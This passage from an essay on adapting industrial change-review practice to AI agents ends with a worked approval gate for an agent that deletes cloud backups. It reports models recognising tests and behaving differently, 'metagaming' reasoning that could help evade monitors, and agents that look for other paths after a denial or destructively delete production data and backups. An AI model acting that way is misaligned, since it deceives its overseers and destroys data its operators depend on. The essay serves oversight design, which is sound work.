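Companies therefore rely mainly on tests, which have errors of their own. In *SFT Drives Gemini’s Safety Properties*, Google DeepMind researchers measured how often a model refuses harmless requests, answers harmful ones and cheats on a programming task. They also ran automatic raters on the model's responses to 50,000 anonymized user prompts, and warned that many of the problems the raters flagged were probably false alarms. If raters flag 30 answers before a change and 45 after it, a reviewer has to read those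 answers before concluding that anything got worse.

A review can be useful even without a diagram of how the agent works. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, because trials and experience had shown what it did. Industrial diagrams can also be incomplete. Torrance's staff had drawings of the slide valve, but the drawings didn't show how much of it had worn away. Still, without a diagram, reviewers have less reason to believe that an agent will behave in an untested situation as it did in the tested ones. An agent may also recognize a test and behave better in order to pass, whereas patients in a medical trial don't behave better to get the drug approved.

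### Models that recognize tests

Unlike a relief valve, which opens at the same pressure whether or not an inspector is watching, an AI model may detect a test from its wording or unrealistic details and may then behave differently.

Needham, Edkins and colleagues measured this ability in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025). They showed models 1,000 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked how likely each was to be a test. Given one transcript of each kind, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the test as the likelier test 83% of the time. Guessing would score 50%, and the human comparison group scored 92%.

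Models also bring up testing unprompted. In 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 said it might be in a test in about 13% of transcripts from an automated audit. By February 2026 the problem had affected an outside review. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found no severe misbehavior in early versions of Claude Opus 4.6. But the model mentioned being tested so often that Apollo thought it could not learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

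OpenAI uses the term "metagaming" for reasoning about tests, grading or oversight that lies outside the task. It observed an increase in such reasoning across safety tests, capability tests and games. The reasoning is harmless by itself, but a model would need it to get around its monitors. OpenAI also warns that models may stop putting this reasoning into words, so counting a model's remarks about tests gives only a minimum estimate of how often it reasons this way.

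A clean test record is weaker statistical evidence if the agent can recognize tests. As calculated earlier, 30,000 clean trials show that an agent fails less than once in 10,000 requests. If the agent recognizes 90% of the trials and behaves unusually well in them, only the other 3,000 are informative, and they show only that it fails less than once in 1,000 requests. That figure also assumes that the unrecognized trials resemble real use. If the agent recognizes every trial, the record is no evidence of how it behaves when it doesn't think it is being tested.

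Volkswagen programmed the software in some of its diesel cars to detect an official emissions test and turn on the full pollution controls. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the discrepancy by measuring emissions while driving the cars. It is worth checking AI agents in a similar way. A company can replay real requests, which contain no artificial details for the agent to recognize, and audit a random sample of what the agent does in use. Testing a few cars was enough to reveal the excess pollution because it occurred on every drive, but an agent that misbehaves only when it sees a rare and valuable opportunity might pass years of audits.

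### Frequent updates and many copies

OSHA allows a chemical plant five years between full hazard analyses, while OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the year before it withdrew the sycophantic update. A reviewer of such a model has much less time than a plant's reviewer, and each mistake affects far more people.

The more copies of an agent are running, the rarer a failure has to be. Suppose an update makes an agent leak a customer's address once in 10 million requests. A company that handles 10,000 requests a day would see this about once in three years, while a developer whose model handles a billion requests a day would see it 100 times a day. All the copies also have the same weaknesses, so a fraudster who finds a trick that works on one company's agent can try it on every other agent built on that model.

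Ordinary software has already had a failure of this kind. On 19 July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and disrupted airlines, hospitals and banks. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but most computers that had already crashed couldn't download the correction, so technicians had to repair many of them by hand. The company had not released this type of update in stages, and afterwards it promised to do so.

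Speed and scale can also make AI changes safer. A developer can restore an old model for every user within a day, whereas an airline has to bring each aircraft into a hangar. If an agent handles a million requests a day, releasing an update to 1% of them produces 30,000 trials in three days. Aviation took years to collect comparable evidence on engines. This helps with failures that people notice soon and can reverse, and a staged release is the way to use it. Developers lose most of the benefit if they skip the stages because they expect to fix mistakes quickly.

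### Investigators and incident reports

The NTSB investigates airliner crashes in the United States. It is independent of the airline and the FAA, can demand documents, and publishes its findings. The CSB has a similar role for chemical accidents. Since 2020, plants have had to tell the CSB about any accidental release that causes a death, a serious injury or more than $1 million in property damage. Al-Douri and colleagues got their 81 cases from these reports. Pilots and controllers can also report problems that fall short of an accident to a confidential system that NASA has run since 1976.

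AI has no independent body with comparable powers. It does have some new reporting rules:

| Rule | What a developer must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents, including certain injuries, catastrophic harm and some cases in which a model deceives its developer outside a test | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
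| The EU's voluntary code of practice | Serious incidents involving the most capable general-purpose models | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 | Safety incidents involving frontier models | 72 hours |

These rules apply to only a few developers. A shop whose refund agent pays out $45,000 to fraudsters would not have to report it under any of them. California keeps individual reports confidential and will publish an anonymized summary each year from 2027. If a summary omits how the failures happened, other companies can learn little from it.

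Volunteers and researchers fill part of the gap. The AI Incident Database collects cases mainly from news stories, so it misses failures that journalists don't hear about. Outside experts can also examine some models by agreement. Google DeepMind (2025) announced a research partnership that gives the UK's AI Security Institute access to its models, data and ideas, and includes joint work on monitoring how models reason. The institute's expertise is valuable, but it can't do the job of the NTSB because it needs the company's consent to investigate.

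Industrial reporting has failed too. Many eMARS entries were too poor to use, and the FAA had thousands of records of close encounters near Reagan airport before the collision. Collecting reports helps only if they contain the right information and somebody has to act on them. AI regulators could easily avoid one mistake by adding three questions to every incident form: what had changed recently, whether anyone had reviewed the change, and what the reviewers had predicted. In ten years, researchers could calculate the figure Laughland could not find.

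### Whether industrial practice transfers

Many safety researchers think these differences are reasons to adapt industrial methods, and that AI companies have neglected obvious ones. In *Risk Assessment at AGI Companies* (2023), Koessler and Schuett reviewed ten techniques from other safety-critical industries, including risk matrices and the STPA method described earlier. They accept that the techniques won't be enough to assess catastrophic risks from AI, but argue that learning from other industries is a straightforward step companies shouldn't skip. Roel Dobbe goes further in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), arguing that it is a mistake to look for safety inside the model because accidents arise from the way software, operators and organizations interact. Most of the failures in this history fit that description. For example, preventing the unauthorized edits to Grok's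 instructions didn't require a theory of neural networks.

Others worry that a familiar procedure makes a poorly understood system look safe. In September 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refueling in flight, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) traced the fire to design flaws, some of which came from modifications the Royal Air Force had made over the years. A formal safety case completed the year before the accident should have found them. Haddon-Cave concluded that the people preparing it had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown successfully for more than 30 years, and that the work had become a paperwork exercise. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), Nancy Leveson, whose methods many AI researchers now borrow, writes that people asked to argue that a system is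 safe tend to look for evidence that it is, and that they should try to show it is unsafe instead.

This objection applies to badly done reviews in any field, and better reviews can resolve it. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares raise one that is harder to resolve this way. They compare advanced AI with space probes, which nobody can repair after launch, with nuclear reactors, which can run out of control faster than operators can respond, and with computer security, where intelligent opponents search for every flaw. They argue that an AI more capable than people would combine all three problems, and that engineers understand such a system far less well than they understand reactors. Industrial safety rules mostly came after disasters, but if the first serious AI failure left nobody able to correct it, no inquiry or improved rule would follow.

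The two sides disagree more about which failures to expect than about procedures. A refund agent makes frequent, inexpensive mistakes that staff can correct, so a company can learn from them as airlines and refineries learned from theirs. The argument of Yudkowsky and Soares is strong for a model that might resist correction, because small failures may not reveal what a large one would look like. A developer can still require separate approvers, a hazard review and a tested rollback for such a model. But the completed file would show only that people had followed the procedure, so the developer would need separate evidence that the model was safe.

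## A worked approval gate for an AI agent

The request, company, people and figures in this section are invented. An AI agent maintains the company's cloud storage, and a person must confirm every deletion it proposes. The platform manager, who operates the agent, wants to let it delete backups older than 90 days without confirmation.

Over the past six months, staff reviewed 12,000 of these requests and refused 6 as wrong. The company expects 2,000 a month, which would take staff about 17 hours a month at 30 seconds each. The manager also argues that with fewer backup requests to confirm, staff could spend longer on riskier requests, such as those to delete a live database. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) similarly treats human attention as a limited budget.

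### The change form

The form covers the five matters that OSHA requires chemical plants to address. The typical form described in the eCFR also has space for training and a pre-startup inspection.

| Part of the form | Entry |
|---|---|
| Change and purpose | The agent deletes backups older than 90 days without confirmation, saving about 17 hours of staff time a month |
| Technical basis | People refused only 6 of 12,000 such requests, and the company can recover a deleted backup for 30 days |
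| Hazards | The agent deletes a backup someone still needs; a wrong date makes it delete many at once; an attacker uses it to destroy backups |
| Procedures affected | The guide for engineers on call, the instructions for restoring data, and the legal team's procedure for preserving evidence |
| Period | 60 days |
| Approver | The head of infrastructure, who is responsible for both staff costs and lost data |

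The reviewers start with the six refusals. Four involved backups that lawyers had ordered the company to keep for a court case, and two involved the last copy of a retired system. The storage service can block both kinds of deletion automatically. This may prevent most of the errors, but the reviewers don't lower their estimate until they have evidence that it does.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners grant permissions, notes that agents look for another path after someone denies a request. After a denial, this agent might change a backup's date, remove a legal hold or shorten the recovery period, so its account must not have permission to do any of these.

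The agent therefore needs its own user account. In December 2025 Amazon's cloud business had a service interruption that the Financial Times linked to Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool. According to The Decoder, the newspaper found that the AI tools had the same permissions as the engineers using them, and that those engineers didn't need a second person's approval. Amazon blames a misconfigured role, not AI, and says the interruption affected one service in one region. It has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. Narrow permissions and a second approver would help whichever explanation is right.

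### Estimating the losses

People refused 1 request in 2,000, so without confirmation the company should expect

2,000 × 1/2,000 = 1 wrong deletion a month.

It can recover most of these. If recovery fails 1% of the time, the expected number of permanent losses is

12 × 0.01 = 0.12 a year,

or about one every eight years.

But the people confirming deletions may have missed some errors. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports an experiment in which participants supervised a simulated agent that sometimes went beyond its task. Those who had to approve every action still allowed 96 of the 238 requests that went beyond the task (40%), and 12 of 34 people let the agent permanently delete an old timesheet. None of the participants worked in software and no real data was at risk, so the company's engineers may do better.

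Wrong requests are also rare, like the tools in the simulated baggage scans described earlier. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) cites miss rates of 30–40% or more in such searches. The staff's 6 refusals would imply 10 wrong requests in total if they missed 40% of them, and 12 if they missed half.

The confirmation screen may be partly to blame. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80 reports users had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt didn't explain what the command would do. A screen that shows only a backup's identification number wouldn't explain that either.

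The reviewers therefore repeat the calculation with twice as many errors. This gives two wrong deletions a month and 0.24 permanent losses a year, or about one every four years. Half of those losses already happen because people miss some errors, and removing confirmation adds the other half by letting through the errors people used to catch. The change adds 0.12 losses a year in both calculations, but the approver has to accept the total of 0.24.

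The company can look for missed errors directly. Backups deleted in the past month are still recoverable, so auditors can examine all 2,000. If people miss half the errors, the auditors should find about one. Finding none would be weak evidence of a lower miss rate, because it would happen 37% of the time even if people missed half.

Staff could also test reviewers by planting wrong requests, as suggested earlier for change reviews. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, found that students searching for a rare letter missed fewer when the experimenters planted extra examples. Planting wrong requests would therefore make reviewers more alert, so the test could overstate how well they had judged the original 12,000.

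### Noticing a mistake in time

The 1% figure assumes that someone notices each mistake within 30 days. People may not notice a missing backup until they need it, which could take months.

Google's *Data Integrity* describes a similar delay. On 6 February 2012, Google Music first ran a new program for removing tracks that users had deleted. Nothing seemed wrong until a user reported skipped tracks on 6 March. The next day, 30 days after the first run, an engineer began tracing the problem to the program. It had wrongly removed about 600,000 tracks belonging to 21,000 users, and about 161,000 of those tracks had no tape backup. With a 30-day recovery period, the first deletions would have become permanent as engineers were finding the cause.

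Suppose staff notice one wrong deletion in ten too late. With twice the recorded errors, the company would permanently lose

24 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01) = 2.6 backups a year.

| Assumptions | Wrong deletions a year | Permanent losses a year |
|---|---|---|
| People caught every error | 12 | 0.12 |
| People missed half the errors | 24 | 0.24 |
| People missed half, and staff notice one wrong deletion in ten too late | 24 | 2.6 |

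Late discovery matters much more than doubling the errors. Google says that most data problems are found within 60 days, and that companies commonly keep deleted data for 15 to 60 days.

The company will accept at most 0.5 permanent losses a year. Nobody knows how quickly its staff notice missing backups, so the reviewers send the request back. The manager changes it so that the storage service keeps everything the agent deletes during the 60-day trial until day 90. Before then, staff will compare the full list of deletions with the legal holds and ask the owner of each system whether anything is missing. The company saves less on storage during the trial, but staff still save the 17 hours a month.

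### The decision

The amended request has to meet five mandatory conditions:

1. The agent can't erase the recovery copies. Testers tried to do so from its account and failed.
2. Recovery works. Staff restored 300 deleted backups without a failure, enough under the 3/*n* rule to support a failure rate of about 1% or less.
3. The storage service blocks the agent from deleting anything newer than 90 days, under a legal hold or without another copy. Testers tried all three.
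4. The expected permanent losses are below 0.5 a year, even with twice the recorded errors. The estimate is 0.24, and the day-90 check deals with late discovery during the trial.
5. The engineer on call can restore confirmation within five minutes, and has practiced doing it.

The request passes all five. Ruth Keller, the head of infrastructure, approves it for 60 days and signs as the risk owner. The confirmation requirement returns automatically when the approval expires. The approval also ends if the model, the agent's tools or the backup settings change.

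Keller limits the agent to 100 deletions a day, and five a day from any one system. The storage service enforces both limits. The loss estimate assumes that errors occur independently, but one wrong date could make thousands of recent backups look old. If the storage service also accepted that date, the agent could delete at most 100 backups before the next day.

Confirmation returns immediately if the agent deletes a protected backup or a test restore fails. It also returns after five wrong deletions of any kind. If the true rate is one wrong deletion a month, this five-deletion limit would stop the trial needlessly about 5% of the time. The chance of stopping it is only 37% at two a month, and 90% at four. Any engineer on call can also restore confirmation without asking Keller.

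The company expects only two to four wrong deletions during the trial, too few to show how often staff would miss a 30-day deadline. It therefore needs a separate test before it makes the permission permanent. For example, staff could delete decoy backups and record how long their owners take to notice.

Keller would have to refuse approval if the testers had found that deleting a backup also erased its recovery copy. The company would then expect 12 to 24 permanent losses a year instead of 0.12 to 0.24, even though the agent's error rate and the time saved would be the same.

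Something similar happened in April 2026 at PocketOS, which makes software for rental businesses. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records that the deletion caused a 30-hour outage. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that the backups were on the same storage volume as the live data. The hosting company, Railway, let a single command erase both without confirmation. Keller's company could fix such a fault by moving the recovery copies to a separate account, and the manager could then apply again.

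### Why every condition must pass

Keller can approve a request only if it passes every mandatory condition. An unknown result counts as a failure. A very low error rate can't compensate for recovery copies that don't work.

A weighted score can allow this kind of compensation. *AI Assurance* (2026), a testing scheme for companies' AI systems, gives weights of 0.4 each to following the user's intent and to factual correctness, and sets the pass mark at 0.8. A system with full marks on both would reach 0.8 even if it scored zero for safety. The scheme prevents this by making safety and factual correctness mandatory, whatever the total score.

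*Trust Is Not a Score* (Zabolotnii, 2026) builds the all-conditions rule into a "runtime assurance contract", a written policy that specifies what an agent may do, what evidence it needs before acting, and when a person must review the action. If a required reviewer isn't available in time, the agent must wait or stop. An approval lapses if the action or the evidence behind it changes before the agent acts.

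Zabolotnii compared the rule with a weighted score on 174 constructed cases in which a coding agent wanted to write a file. Half the cases were harmless, and the other 87 contained a fault, such as a hidden password or a path leading outside the agent's permitted folder. The correct response was to block 63 of the faulty cases and send 24 to human review.

The score and the all-conditions rule used the same three warning signals. The score came from an example in a software vendor's documentation, which gave the signals weights of 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25 and blocked any action that scored 0.6 or more. No signal could reach 0.6 alone, so the score blocked an action only if at least two appeared together. It let through 56 of the 63 actions that needed blocking and all 24 that needed review, while the all-conditions rule let through none of either group.

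A score can match the all-conditions rule. When Zabolotnii tuned the weights and threshold in hindsight, the two made the same decision in every case, including two needless refusals. With on/off signals, they always agree if the refusal threshold is no higher than the smallest weight, because any one signal is then enough to refuse. The practical advantage of the explicit rule is that nobody can bring compensation back by adjusting a weight.

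The perfect result also overstates how well the rule works, because Zabolotnii had improved the checks after they missed seven faults in a first run. For a harder test, an OpenAI model wrote 124 new cases, 79 of them faulty. It was given the policy but not told how the checks worked. The all-conditions rule and the tuned score let through the same 35 of the 79 faulty cases.

Nineteen of those 35 misses are debatable. Eleven involved placeholder passwords that the checks deliberately ignore, six involved a fault the checks were never meant to catch, and two resulted from the test setup. The other 16 are real misses, about a quarter of the 62 faults. They include passwords inside database addresses and unusual ways of switching off a program's tests.

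No decision rule can catch a hazard that nobody checks for. Suppose Keller's company has recently switched to incremental backups, each of which stores only what has changed since the previous one. Last week's backup may then be useless without a full copy made 95 days ago. The agent could delete that copy without breaking the 90-day rule, and all five conditions would still pass. The 300 test restores wouldn't reveal the problem, because staff tested only the deleted backups, not the ones that remained.

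The reviewers could add a check for linked backups, but only if they foresee the problem. Restoring a sample of the remaining backups every week would be a broader test. A failed restore would reveal damage from this cause and from others nobody foresaw, hopefully while the full copy is still recoverable.

### The industrial steps and their equivalents

The table matches each industrial step to its part in this gate.

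| Industrial step | Part in this gate | Evidence needed | Likeliest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether a change needs review | Any new kind of deletion without confirmation goes to review | A comparison of permitted deletions with the last reviewed version | Someone treats the change as routine housekeeping |
| Hazard review | Reviewers study the six refusals and estimate permanent losses | Refusal records, an audit of approved deletions, and tests of the recovery copies | Nobody asks about a hazard such as linked backups |
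| Approval | The platform manager proposes and Keller decides | A signed record, and a list of accounts that can change the setting | One person can make the change alone, as The Decoder reports of Amazon's engineers |
| Time limit | Confirmation returns after 60 days | A test showing that the permission expires automatically | Managers keep extending it without rechecking the conditions |
| Approval in advance | None during the trial; a later plan could cover new storage regions | A list of permitted regions and the tests each must pass | A new region handles recovery copies differently |
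| Relaxation in stages | A 60-day trial with at most 100 deletions a day | The number of wrong deletions and how soon staff noticed them | Managers take a few quiet weeks as proof that losses are rare |
| Pre-startup safety review | Testers try forbidden deletions from the agent's live account | A log showing that the storage service blocked each attempt | The tests use different settings from the live system |
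| Monitoring | Staff compare wrong deletions with the predicted one or two a month | Weekly test restores and reports from system owners | Nobody notices a missing backup until they need it |
| Rollback | The engineer on call restores confirmation, and staff recover wrongly deleted backups | A timed drill and successful test restores | Confirmation returns after the recovery copies have expired |
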